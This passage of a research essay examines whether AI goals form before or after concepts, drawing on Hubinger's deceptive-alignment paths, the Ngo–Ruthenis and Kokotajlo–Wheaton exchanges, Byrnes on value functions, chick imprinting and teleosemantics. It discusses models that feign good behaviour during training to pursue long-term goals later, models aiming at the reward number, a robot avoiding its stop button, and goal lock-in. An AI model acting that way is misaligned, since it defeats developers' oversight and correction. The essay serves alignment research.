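He agrees that all of this is very speculative, and there is still little direct evidence. Researchers can measure whether a model's preferences are coherent. They aren't if, for example, the model prefers an improved version of A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A. An influential experiment found that language models have surprisingly coherent values, and that this coherence emerged as models got larger. *Incoherent Values?*, a preprint that tests preferences in a different way, finds that models are still some way from fully coherent.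 Neither result is much evidence about systematization itself. A model could have learned coherent preferences directly from text. To see narrow values turn into cases of a broad one, researchers would have to follow the same model through training.

### Whether the old value survives

Ruthenis had proposed much the same model a year before Ngo, but had changed position by the time Ngo published his. In an exchange under *Value systematization*, Ruthenis asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z for themselves would rewrite itself to value W just because W is a simpler idea that generates all three. The agent might use W as a shortcut in quick decisions, but it would still check that it was getting X, Y and Z.

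Ruthenis's alternative starts from the fact that people and machines can model the world at several levels, such as individuals, social groups and countries. Let u(x) be how much the agent values a detailed state x, and let h be a summary of the state at a higher level. The agent can then score the summary by the average value of the detailed states that are likely under it:

u′(h) = E[u(x) | h].

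In one of Ruthenis's examples, an agent cares only whether its friends Alice and Bob are happy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it counts one point for each happy friend, and that each is happy with probability 0.8 in a prosperous economy and 0.5 in a slump. Prosperity then has an expected score of 1.6 and a slump 1.0, so the agent will work for prosperity and may appear to care about humanity. But if Alice and Bob move somewhere the economy doesn't affect, the two scores become equal and the agent loses interest in the economy. An agent that had systematized its love of Alice and Bob into a love of people would keep working for prosperity. Humans often do the same, which Ruthenis attributes to drift, because people forget which of their aims were only means.

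Ngo replied that the detailed level doesn't stay fixed while the agent builds higher ones. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed up with their theology, that organisms suit their environments. Darwin's theory both explained that idea and changed it. Similarly, someone with rules against lying and causing harm may not have settled what to do when the rules conflict, or even what counts as a lie. They can keep the rules and accept that they are unclear in many cases, or adopt a simpler principle and accept that the rules may change.

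Much of the disagreement then concerned Ruthenis's example of an agent that wants a particular gear to turn once a minute. Ruthenis argued that learning what the gear does for the whole machine doesn't change the agent's understanding of the gear itself, so the agent has no reason to want anything different. Ngo answered that the gear may wear down or have its material gradually replaced, and then the agent must decide what counts as the same gear. "The gear that moves the piston" might be a much simpler thing to care about. Ruthenis thought the agent would only be discovering what it had valued all along. Someone who means to send money to a friend and finds that they have the wrong account number will correct the number, and their feelings about the friend will stay the same.

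Ngo and Ruthenis had narrowed their disagreement by the end. Ngo accepted that an agent with a perfect world model could treat its higher-level aims purely as means. Ruthenis accepted that a preference for simplicity could change an agent's values, but doubted that it is usually strong enough to override them, because the simplest option would be to have no values at all.

Each side is partly right about a network early in training. Its concepts are crude, so Ruthenis's assumption of an accurate world model doesn't hold. But Ngo's argument assumes that the network can notice when its values don't make sense, and such a network can't. It always produces some output. If the delivery robot's pull towards the light conflicts with its pull towards the dock, the stronger one wins, and no gap in its values becomes apparent unless the result lowers its score. Ngo's reason for systematizing therefore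 fits a capable system that reflects on its aims. In a simpler system, the systematizing has to come from the training process.

The engineers could test for the difference by offering the robot a spare battery whose charge doesn't show on the green light. If stored energy has replaced the light as its goal, the robot should accept the battery and ignore the light. If it has only learned that stored energy usually keeps the light on, it should go back to the dock.

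### Proxies that form before knowledge of training

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, is concerned with one gap in the network's world model, its lack of knowledge about its own training. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), he considers a world of "high path dependence", in which the final model depends heavily on the route training took. He cites experiments in which researchers fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on the same data and got models that generalised very differently.

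Hubinger's example is an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the aim is to reach a gold coin. In one experiment the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right. Early on, an agent like this picks up many such proxies, along with a good deal of information about its world, but it doesn't know that there is a training process. Later it finds out. From there, Hubinger describes three possible paths:

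- Training perfects the proxies before the model understands that it is in training. The model then has nothing to gain from deception.
- Training replaces the proxies with a pointer, a link to the place in the world model that represents what the developers want.
- Training keeps the proxies but makes them long-term. The model then becomes like Carlsmith's coin collector, and behaves well in training only to get its coins later.

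He thinks the first path is unlikely and the third is easier than the second. A pointer has to pick out exactly the right thing, and each mistake lowers performance. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but not if a human raised it. On the third path, training only has to extend the proxies over longer periods, and the model can use its existing planning ability to pursue them.

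The difficulty of the third path depends on what the proxies consist of. Hubinger distinguishes a gold-coin detector, which affects the agent's actions and may make many mistakes, from the world model's understanding of real gold coins. A goal about coins in the distant future can't rely on the detector alone, because the detector has no future images to examine. The planner would need to connect the detector to its concept of coins and represent a time after training. This seems feasible for coins, but it is much less clear what "go right" would mean as a long-term goal for an agent that has left the game. So Hubinger's short step assumes either that the proxies are already in concepts the planner can use or that training can easily translate them into such concepts. In the second case, the translation is itself a good part of the reinterpretation.

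Hubinger's story requires proxies to form before the model knows about its training, but not before it has a world model. He expects most early improvement to come from understanding the world, and points out that developers use far more computing power on pretraining than on fine-tuning. A proxy could therefore form late, in a rich ontology, but still before the model knows that it is in training. He also says that his clean story is almost certainly false as a description of real systems, which will be messier.

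The accounts differ on whether goals can keep broadening after training stops. If the juice example is the right model, a disposition stops spreading once the rewards stop. In Hubinger's story, too, training makes the proxies long-term. Ruthenis, by contrast, expects compilation to happen while the agent is thinking, even with all its parameters fixed, and Ngo allows for goals to broaden through either training or thinking. If Ruthenis or Ngo is right, an inspection at the end of training might find only narrow goals in a system that will later conclude that it wants something much broader.

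### Whether later training removes the crude goal first

This view assumes that the early disposition lasts long enough to be reinterpreted, which it might not. If the developers move the coin, an agent that always goes right will start to lose, and training will weaken the habit. Hubinger's second path is another example, in which a new circuit gradually replaces the old proxies because it selects better actions. The final goal might then have no connection to the first one.

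Hubinger replies that improving a proxy brings diminishing returns. As long as the coin stays on the right, correcting the model's habit of going right doesn't improve performance, and even when the coin moves occasionally, the model may gain more from understanding its world better. Training improves the proxies and this understanding together, so it would be odd for the proxies to become perfect before the model had learned that it was in training. This argument is persuasive for a complicated objective, but Hubinger accepts that a simple one, such as predicting text, might be easy to learn exactly.

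Ruthenis similarly argues that once a merged goal agrees with the training objective in 95% of cases, training will mostly make the agent better at pursuing the goal it has. Suppose an agent's score is the share of cases in which its goal is right, multiplied by its competence. With a share of 0.95 and a competence of 0.5, it scores 0.475. A perfect goal would raise this only to 0.5, while an increase in competence to 0.6 would raise it to 0.57. But training adjusts all the parameters at every step, so there will be pressure to correct the goal for as long as the remaining 5% of cases come up. The argument is therefore a reason to expect the correction to be delayed, but not to expect the flawed goal to survive indefinitely. A delay may be enough, though, if the agent will soon be able to protect its goal.

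A commenter on *Value Formation* argued that if heuristics with access to search already do well in training, there is little pressure to turn them into explicit goals, so the reinterpretation may never begin. Ruthenis replied that this depends on how varied the training is. A person who lives in one society can get by just knowing its customs, but someone who keeps moving between societies needs to work out what customs are for. By this reasoning, varied training favours reinterpretation, but it also creates more situations in which a crude goal fails and training corrects it.

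Ngo suggests that goals learned early may also persist if they are stored in a network's earlier layers, which are harder to change because the learning signal can fade as it travels back through the network. But many modern networks have shortcut connections that reduce this fading, and nobody has shown that early goals are stored in early layers.

Ngo also describes an opposing pressure, which is that a network may be simpler without a goal that rarely affects what the model does. In his third path, Hubinger argues that once a model behaves well only as a means to its long-term goal, training has almost no further effect on what the goal is, because a model whose goal is coins and one whose goal is stamps behave identically. He makes an exception for regularization, meaning methods such as weight decay that favour simpler networks. Ngo argues that this exception could be important, because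 a network motivated directly by human values might be simpler than one that reaches the same behaviour through a separate goal. In any case, Hubinger's argument applies only after a goal has become long-term, and the objection is about the period before that.

Experiments can measure how long early dispositions last, and Hubinger proposed one in *Sticky goals* (2022). His own expectations lend little support to the proxy-first story. He leans slightly towards "low path dependence", in which similar training runs end in much the same simple solution whatever happened early on. He still expects deception in that case, because many different long-term goals would lead to the same good behaviour and some of them are very simple to specify. That argument doesn't require a crude goal to survive from early training.

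## The view that a goal can pick out its object by role

A new employee can set out to do whatever the client wants before she knows anything about the client. What she learns later only tells her how to achieve this goal, so she doesn't have to replace it. On the role-based view, a network could likewise start by pursuing "X, whatever that turns out to mean", and its world model would later specify what X is. Some "dormant" goals would then be goals in a fairly literal sense. A network could have the goal of doing whatever the grader rewards from early in training, and the goal might have little visible effect until the network learned who or what the grader was.

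### Kokotajlo's question and Wheaton's answer

This idea came up in the comments on Wheaton's essay about the order in which models acquire properties. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that a model will probably come to pursue the training goal if it understands that goal before it has goals of its own, but he asked how much understanding this takes. If it takes a lot, a model with only a rough idea of the training goal has a proxy that superficially resembles it, and the usual argument for deceptive alignment still works.

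Kokotajlo thought the answer depended on how complicated the circuitry for "X, whatever that turns out to mean" is compared with the circuitry for X itself. In his example, X is a young model's rough concept of "reward over the next hour or so". A more capable model might have a precise concept, X′, which is reward as a machine learning textbook defines it, discounted at a particular rate, for one particular model on one date. X′ may be what X turns out to mean. If so, some process refines X into X′, and a model whose goal is "X, whatever that turns out to mean" would follow that process faithfully. It would also avoid pursuing X in ways that interfered with the process, so it would not "lock in" its first rough idea.

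Kokotajlo found Wheaton's story plausible if minds can pick out a goal's object by role in a simple way. If doing so takes messy and complicated circuitry, a model will form its goal while the concept is still rough, and keep that goal. The model might also make the goal more precise in a way that nobody intended, which Kokotajlo regarded as the same failure. A model that needs such circuitry would probably end up with the training goal only if it understood that goal perfectly when it first formed goals.

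Wheaton replied that the model only has to point at its best current estimate of the training goal, not represent "whatever that turns out to mean". As the estimate improves, so does the goal, because the model doesn't represent the estimate and the target as different. He assumed that networks model the world mostly in their earlier layers and make decisions in later ones, so the decision-making part uses concepts from the world model instead of building its own.

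According to Wheaton, a model whose goal is its own flawed idea of what the developers want has only that one idea of what they want, so it has nothing to hide. Training could in principle build a second, more accurate concept beside the first. Wheaton expects training to correct the existing concept instead, because that improves the score immediately, while a small step towards a second concept wouldn't be enough to make deception useful. By contrast, a model that wants to make paperclips can score well by using its concept of what the developers want, and it can keep improving that concept without changing its goal.

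Kokotajlo also doubted that the training goal would be what the developers had in mind. Human raters have systematic biases and will sometimes reward a lie. Developers often train a separate model to predict the raters' judgements, and its score is stored in a computer as a number. A model that keeps correcting its estimate of the training goal to fit the rewards could end up aiming for high ratings from those people, or for a high value of the stored number. Wheaton's argument doesn't cover models that pursue reward directly, though he considered them a more plausible danger. But the objection matters for any role-defined goal, since what the developers want may differ from what training rewards.

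Finally, Kokotajlo asked why people don't develop in the way Wheaton described, and whether children who learned early about the reward circuitry in their brains would grow up to live for reward. He considered two answers, that some people do seem to care only about their own happiness and that infants may acquire goals before they can form even a rough idea of reward, but he found neither strong. Wheaton replied that gradient descent is a poor model of how people acquire values. For example, people sometimes change their values soon after reading a philosophical argument, and it is unclear what the reward signal would be in that case.

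### How the two mechanisms would differ in behaviour

A hypothetical calculation can show how a goal of Kokotajlo's kind differs from Wheaton's pointer. Suppose the delivery robot has formed a concept of its scoring system. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the system rewards the green light and a 40% chance that it rewards stored energy. One dock only turns on the light, and another only charges the battery. Choosing the right dock earns 1 point. The robot can first read a manual that settles the question, but only by giving up 0.1 points.

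If the robot's goal is whatever the system rewards, guessing is worth 0.6 and reading the manual is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it reads. If its goal is its best current estimate of what the system rewards, the goal is the light, and going straight to the light is worth 1. Reading subtracts 0.1 and has a 40% chance of sending the robot to the other dock, which is worth nothing under its current goal. Reading is therefore worth only 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and a robot that can foresee this won't read the manual, which locks in its current goal in the way that concerned Kokotajlo.

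So a network with Wheaton's pointer benefits from better concepts when it happens to acquire them, but it has no reason to look for them and may have reason to avoid them. Wheaton could answer that the robot can't predict the change, because it doesn't account for the possibility that its estimate is wrong. That is plausible for a network with only one relevant concept. But a model trained on much of the internet probably has separate concepts of what raters reward, what developers write in their guidelines, what they mean by those guidelines, and what is ethical. It can detect that these sometimes conflict, and its behaviour then depends on which concept its decisions use.

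The two kinds of goal also differ after training stops. If someone convinces a model that its grader now rewards something new, a model whose goal is whatever the grader rewards should change its behaviour at once. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have tested something similar by giving models contrasting beliefs about graders. A model with a plain goal about green lights should not change its behaviour. A model with Wheaton's pointer should change only if the new belief alters the particular concept its decisions use.

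There is no good measurement of the complexity that Kokotajlo asked about, but it may be low for language models. To predict a story well, a model has to handle sentences like "she ordered whatever he was having" and work out from later text what she got. So the ability to represent something by a description and later identify it probably exists before fine-tuning, though fine-tuning still has to connect it to the model's choices. For the original robot, which learned almost from scratch, the goal "whatever that light indicates" is likely to need more circuitry than "green light", and it earns no extra points as long as the light works.

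### Wanting something one only partly understands

In the 1970s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that people can talk and think about things they barely understand. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain Putnam's best-known example. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids that each community had been talking about. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell elms from beeches but can still refer to elms, because they use "elm" for whatever tree the experts use it for.

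Burge describes a patient who believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the belief is false, but it is false for that reason only if it is about arthritis. If the patient's community had also used the word for thigh pains, a patient with the same physical history would have had a different belief, which would have been true. Burge's argument applies to attitudes in general, so it should extend to wanting. The patient can want a cure for arthritis without knowing what arthritis is.

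But people's actions don't always depend on what their words refer to. Suppose a gardener orders an elm and the nursery sends a beech. If she would return the tree once an expert told her it was a beech, her choices depend on what "elm" refers to. If she just wanted shade, she will keep it.

Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Luke, who knows nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano except one sentence, which wrongly credits him with a proof by Kurt Gödel. When Luke repeats the sentence, he still refers to Peano, even though what he believes is true only of Gödel. Suppose Luke admires the proof and decides to read Peano's collected works. Once he learns that the proof is Gödel's, he will probably read Gödel instead. The description "the person who proved this" guided his choice, even though the name he used referred to Peano. To predict what a network will do, we likewise need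 to know which descriptions guide its choices, and a theory of what its words refer to may not provide this.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a language model's words refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's training text have a history of being used by people to refer to things. On their view, if the model belongs to those people's linguistic community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, whatever information it has about him. They do not claim to have proved that the model belongs to that community, and they leave aside whether the model itself refers to Peano or only its words do.

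Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that meaning requires intentions, which language models lack. In one of their examples, a woman thinks she sees a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck in the window. The object is actually a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else assumes that she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that what she said was false, because she meant the animal. They accept that speakers sometimes defer to others. For instance, the woman could report an overheard remark about a bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant. But they think that this is rare for ambiguous words, and that the report still gets its meaning from somebody's intention.

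Deference may also need an intention. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out, Putnam assumes that speakers can intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as everyone else. The paper also cites an argument by Mollo and Millière that fine-tuning on human feedback could help connect a model's representations to the world, because the people giving feedback judge text by a standard outside it.

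If deference requires an intention to follow other people's usage, it can't explain how a network gets its first goal, since that intention is already much like a goal. Deference could still explain how a network that has a disposition like this acquires further goals about things it doesn't yet understand. A weaker kind of deference may be enough for predicting behaviour. A language model might change how it uses "elm" after an expert corrects it, and then choose a different tree. One can test for this without deciding whether the model's words have meaning. The delivery robot has no language, so it can't defer to other speakers.

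### How chicks learn whom to follow

In filial imprinting, newly hatched chicks, ducklings and goslings follow a conspicuous object, usually their mother, and learn to recognise it. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses this example to ask how genes can attach an instinct to a concept that the animal learns only after it hatches. The genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent one particular goose.

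In Byrnes's sketch, a gosling has an innate circuit that detects roughly mother-like objects. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, signals from this circuit train another circuit to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at, and then the training stops permanently. Afterward, the trained circuit helps reward the gosling for being near the object and for planning to get near it. In effect, the gosling hatches with a slot for a mother, which learning fills. Byrnes considers this plausible but says he has not read the literature deeply enough to know whether it is correct.

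Experiments on chicks support the division between an innate detector and later learning. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) reports that chicks are drawn to features of the head and neck, especially the natural arrangement of eyes and mouth. They will approach a stuffed duck or polecat as well as a stuffed fowl. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, chicks hatched in darkness preferred points of light that moved like an animal, even when the animal was a cat. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* reports that chicks are also innately attracted to red and to self-propelled movement. These features help a chick find a hen, but they don't amount to a concept of a mother.

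Chicks learn about individual objects through a partly separate mechanism. When researchers damaged a region of the forebrain called the IMM, chicks lost their learned preferences for coloured boxes and cylinders but kept some of their preference for a stuffed fowl. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) also describes a neurotoxin that impaired imprinting at a dose that left the innate attraction intact. Fifteen minutes with a rotating, illuminated box produced a preference that lasted at least two days. Chicks needed four 50-minute sessions to tell a familiar model hen from another with similar plumage.

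The innate attractions influence the result but do not determine it. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* notes that chicks form a stronger preference for an object if it is a kind they approach spontaneously. The birds can also learn something quite abstract. In an experiment that McCabe describes, ducklings imprinted on an object whose two halves were either the same or different, then chose between new objects. Those that had seen matching halves preferred a new object with matching halves, so they had learned a relation as well as a particular appearance.

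The evidence from chicks doesn't fit Byrnes's suggestion that the slot stays fixed after the critical period. In one experiment, chicks that had imprinted on a ball of one colour came to prefer a ball of another colour after spending a long time with it. In another, chicks returned to their first preference after three days of isolation, and in a third, they returned to it whichever object had come first. The first attachment therefore has a lasting advantage, but later experience can override it for a while.

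Imprinting shows that a tendency to approach something can exist before the animal has any representation of the individual it will follow. It is weaker evidence for a goal like "my mother, whoever she is", because there is no sign that a chick attached to a red box would abandon the box if it found out which hen had laid its egg. Biologists use "mother" to describe the role, but the chick has a crude detector, and what it follows depends on what it happens to see. Evolution also had many generations to produce a tendency whose object is filled in later, whereas a network that starts from random parameters has such a tendency only if its designers add it or training creates it.

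### A separate function that scores new concepts

In a discussion with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, Byrnes described another way for goals to extend to new concepts. In this design, the world model produces thoughts and plans, and a separate value function scores them. A fixed reward function provides the correct answers after the fact, and learning keeps adjusting the value function to match them. The agent chooses plans by their current scores. Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this, with the world model in the cortex and the value function in the striatum, a deeper region.

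A simplified version shows how a new concept acquires value. Let xᵢ be how active concept i is in the current thought, and let wᵢ be the value that the agent has learned to give it. The total score is V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and after a reward r each value changes by

Δwᵢ = α(r − V)xᵢ,

where α is a small learning rate. A newly formed concept starts with w = 0. If it is active when the reward is higher than V, it gains value. The agent doesn't have to translate an old goal into the new concept, because experience attaches value to the concept directly, much as the baby in the juice example came to want juice through repeated rewards.

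Suppose the delivery robot has such a value function, and its concept of the green light already has a value of 1. If the reward is always 1 when the light is on, the prediction is correct, so a new concept of stored energy gains no value even if it is active every time. Byrnes describes this kind of learning as "finders keepers" because the first good predictor keeps its value until a better one appears.

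But if r also counts the points still to come, the light alone is a poor predictor. Suppose r is 1 when the battery is nearly empty and 2 when it is full, and the concept of stored energy is active only when the battery is full. The first time the robot uses this concept, the error is 1, and with α = 0.1 the values of the light and stored energy concepts each rise by 0.1. After many trials with the battery nearly empty and many with it full, each value is about 1. So stored energy becomes valuable to the robot because it helps to predict reward.

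A value function can score only the concepts it receives. Rats easily learn to avoid a taste that comes before nausea, or to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, but they don't easily learn to link tastes with shocks or sounds with nausea. Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea may receive information about taste but not about sound. If the robot's value function received only camera features, it would never value stored energy as such, however good the robot's world model was.

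Wentworth had proposed something closer to a role-defined goal. He thinks agents have a model of their own rewards, and that their values are a hidden variable in that model, which they have to estimate. This lets an agent distinguish what it really values from something that merely hijacks its rewards, such as heroin. Byrnes asked what would connect this particular variable to the agent's decisions, and what would happen if the world model didn't contain it. He pointed out that young children probably have no model of their own values, and that a person's idea of their values is distinct from the values themselves, just as their idea of their arm is distinct from the arm. Wentworth was unsure how the connection worked, but suggested some of the structure might be innate. He also accepted that people sometimes knowingly act against their values, so their estimate of those values can't be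 what directly controls their actions.

In Byrnes's design, the learning rule tracks reward, but the agent does not aim at reward. He illustrates this with cocaine, which he has never tried. He knows it would cause very intense feelings, but he is mostly indifferent to the thought of taking it, because reading about a reward changes the value function much less than experiencing it. An agent that wanted whatever produces reward would be tempted by cocaine as soon as it read about its effects.

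The concept still has to come before the desire. Byrnes holds that people can't like something they have never conceived of. A reader suggested that a cat lover might already like a kind of cat they had yet to meet. Byrnes replied that people don't claim to have liked their boyfriend a year before they first saw him. Before the concept forms, there is only a procedure that would give it a value.

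That procedure can go wrong. Byrnes points out that the value function is most likely to misjudge a clever agent's new ideas, because they are unlike anything that has been rewarded before. His design also differs from most current language models, which have no separate value function when they answer a question. Some training methods use one, but developers usually discard it after training.

### The concepts that a role requires

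A goal to get "whatever the grader rewards" requires some concept of a grader and of rewarding, so the argument that concepts must come first still applies to the concepts in the description. If the grader is also picked out by a description, perhaps "whatever keeps changing how I behave", that description requires concepts of change and of the network itself. The chain of descriptions must end in something that the network can already detect.

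This is harmless when the chain soon ends in concepts much simpler than the object. The robot can look for whatever its light indicates without knowing any physics. The chick's case is even simpler, because its chain ends in an innate detector. In such cases, a network needs some concept before it can have the goal, but it may pursue the object for a long time before it has a concept of the object itself.

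The regress is a problem when the description requires as much understanding as the concept it is meant to replace. "Whatever lets people correct me" contains most of the idea of oversight, so it can't explain how a robot that knows only about hands and buttons could have an early goal about oversight. "Whatever the developers intend" also requires the idea that people have aims and that these may differ from what they reward. A language model may well have these ideas before fine-tuning begins, but a network that learns from scratch would have to learn them first.

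A goal that picks out its object by role can also become ambiguous if later learning splits the role. A young network might have a single concept of a grader, formed from cases in which the raters' judgments, the stored score and the developers' intentions all matched. If it later learns that these are different things, "whatever the grader rewards" will fit several objects that call for different actions, and the original goal may not settle which one is right. The network then has to reinterpret the goal, as it would a crude goal about green lights. This will probably be common with abstract roles, because early training seldom requires a network to separate the candidates.

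People can often settle such cases by asking someone, as the gardener can ask an expert about her tree. During training, new rewards can settle some of them too, if the candidates lead to different scores. After training, the network has to look for the answer itself and change its behavior to fit. One could test this by telling a model that its grader has been misreading its answers. The model should ask how to correct the mistake if its goal is what the grader meant to reward, but keep giving the answers that the grader misreads if its goal is the score.

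## The view that early networks have no definite goals

On all the views so far, an early disposition is about something in particular, even if only a green light. But several descriptions may fit a simple disposition equally well, with nothing in the network or its history to favour one of them. The question of whether the goal or the concept came first would then have no definite answer. Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar case in frogs.

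### What a frog snaps at

A frog snaps at small, dark things that move across its field of view. In a pond, these are often flies, which it eats, but it will also snap at a pellet from a BB gun. The brain state that links the sight to the snap might represent a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving thing.

Much of the debate concerns teleosemantics, a family of theories on which the content of a mental state depends on the state's function, usually meaning the effects that led natural selection to favour it. Jerry Fodor objected that functions can't settle whether the frog represents flies or dark specks. If the two always went together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other.

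The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the standard reply, that selection favours a trait for what it causes. Hearts pump and also make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is their function. But this doesn't settle whether a frog's response represents dark specks or food. Frogs fed themselves by responding to dark specks, so the look of the specks and the nutrients in the flies both contributed to their success.

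Fred Dretske raised a related problem about bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside them line up with the Earth's field and guide them down to safe sediment, but a bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water that kills them. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate safe water, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. Dretske at first suggested that a creature represents something definite only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. By that standard, a frog with a fixed reflex doesn't represent anything definite.

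Ruth Millikan holds that the state represents frog food. She looks at the system that uses the state, here the prey-catching system, and asks what had to be true for that system to do its job in the past. Catching a speck helped only when the speck was food. Critics reply that catching food also helped only when the food wasn't infected and no crow was waiting to eat the frog, so the content could become absurdly specific.

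Karen Neander thinks the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, rather than something nutritious. A frog's eyes don't respond to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected them for responding to it. A frog can still make mistakes on this account, as when one with brain damage attacks an experimenter's hand. But the frog's eyes respond to small, dark, moving things only by responding to patterns of light, and several philosophers think Neander can't explain why the state doesn't represent those patterns instead.

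Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that we don't need to choose between the candidate meanings of the frog's state. Each candidate is a means to the next, because the frog tracks specks in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to get food. If 70 of every 100 specks it snaps at are flies, and each fly provides one meal, the frog gets 70 meals. That total is the same whether the state means "speck" and is correct 100 times, with an average of 0.7 meals each time, or means "fly" and is correct 70 times, with one meal each time.

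Bergman compares this to vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but "bald" plainly doesn't apply to someone with a full head of hair. Similarly, the frog's state has no single content, but it clearly isn't about helicopters. Bergman's main evidence is that philosophers can't even agree on which answer a good theory should give. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* likewise finds a consensus that no proposed solution is convincing. Disagreement among philosophers is weak evidence that a question has no answer. A stronger argument is that each side describes a real part of how the frog's reflex came to succeed, and no further fact about the frog seems likely to decide between them.

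### Signals that describe and direct at once

The frog's state is also hard to divide into a concept and a goal. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, borrows the example of a grocery list from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If the list doesn't match what is in the shopper's bag, the mistake is in the list when it is a record of what the shopper bought, and in the bag when it is a shopping list. Millikan proposes that some representations describe and direct at the same time, and names them after Doctor Dolittle's two-headed animal.

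Millikan's simplest example is a hen's food call. The call brings the chicks to the food, so it means something like "come here and eat". It helps them only if there is food, so it also means "here's food now". Millikan assumes that the call leads straight to the movement, without the chicks first forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat, and working out what to do.

A pushmi-pullyu representation is therefore more primitive than a belief combined with a desire. An animal can't use a pure description or a pure goal until it combines the two, which requires some capacity for inference. Millikan expects separate beliefs and desires to have evolved later, from states that both described the world and directed action.

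The delivery robot's swerve fits this account well. Suppose one unit in its network becomes active when a hand approaches the stop button, and this activity turns the wheels away. The activity means both "hand here" and "turn away". If the unit does nothing else, the network has no separate concept of a hand that a goal could precede or follow. The question of which came first arises only once the network can use information about hands without swerving, for example to predict when someone will load a parcel.

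In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that if core teleosemantics is right and simple representations have both descriptive and imperative content, then all representations must have both, and the label "pushmi-pullyu" would no longer pick out primitive states. For networks, though, one can distinguish primitive states without a theory of content, by checking whether a state always prompts the same behaviour or whether its effects depend on other states.

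Papineau, in *Is Representation Rife?*, uses a similar distinction. A belief that there is ice cream in the fridge has no characteristic effect, because what someone does about it depends on what they want. In frogs, separate visual channels guide snapping, steering around obstacles and jumping away from threats, and damage to the visual system can disrupt one of these abilities while sparing the others. Papineau concludes that the snapping signal has content only relative to a larger system that someone chooses to consider. It means "fly" relative to the system that catches prey, "stomach-filler" relative to the one that swallows it, and "nutrient source" relative to the one that digests it.

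However, getting past this stage doesn't take much. Papineau would accept a simple set of innate reactions as enough, as long as separate drives and sensory states combined to trigger them. Even bees may be partly past it. Bees fly to nectar in response to another bee's dance, but Millikan notes that they ignore a dance that points to a place they know is covered by water.

Language models are probably past this early stage before fine-tuning begins, since pretraining uses the same information in many different predictions. When Arghal and colleagues probed their maze-solving language model, they could decode both a map and plans of several moves. The map can serve whatever goal the prompt states, unlike a hen's call, which is tied to one response. The claim that early networks have no definite goals is therefore much more plausible for networks that learn from scratch.

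### Networks without a goal slot

For a network, training takes the place of natural selection, and many supporters of teleosemantics accept that learning can give a state a function. But a network early in training has very little learning history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the philosopher Nicholas Shea's response to the thought experiment of Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by accident. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can acquire it as Swampman learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure.

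A randomly initialised network starts with even less than Swampman, because it lacks his internal organisation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains the content of states in a system that already uses them in an organised way, but not how that organisation first appears. If so, teleosemantic theories are least helpful for the period in which the order of goals and concepts is disputed.

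People who talk about early goals often assume what Carlsmith calls clean goal-directedness, in which a network has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. Training could then change the goal, and the engine would immediately pursue the new one. One could ask when gold coins became the goal and whether the engine had a concept of coins by then.

A messier network may have nothing that corresponds to the slot. Carlsmith's human examples include someone who doesn't want cookies until they pass the jar and find themselves grabbing one, and a bond trader whose rules of thumb work well for bonds but would fail for cryptocurrency. It is hard to say how much of the trader's skill is belief, habit or taste. Changing what such a network pursues might also require changing its heuristics and patterns of attention, so there would be no single place for training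 to install a goal.

Carlsmith describes a cautious attitude towards such a model. Someone could accept that it reliably earns high reward in training and may act competently elsewhere, but decline to predict that its actions elsewhere will serve a single goal. They might call it "a policy", meaning only a rule for turning situations into actions. This seems a sensible starting point for a network in its first weeks. It becomes harder to maintain as networks improve because, as Carlsmith points out, people want AI systems that can work out how to do unfamiliar tasks. A messy network could also still have a definite goal, since a tangle of heuristics could follow the green light in every situation anyone tries.

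Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their targets include MacDermott and colleagues' formal version of the behavioural reading. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves optimally, and so does a stone. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero for goals that a system can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that every behaviour then gets the same score. Another group's method deals with some of these cases by first estimating what a system can do, then measuring how much of that ability it uses.

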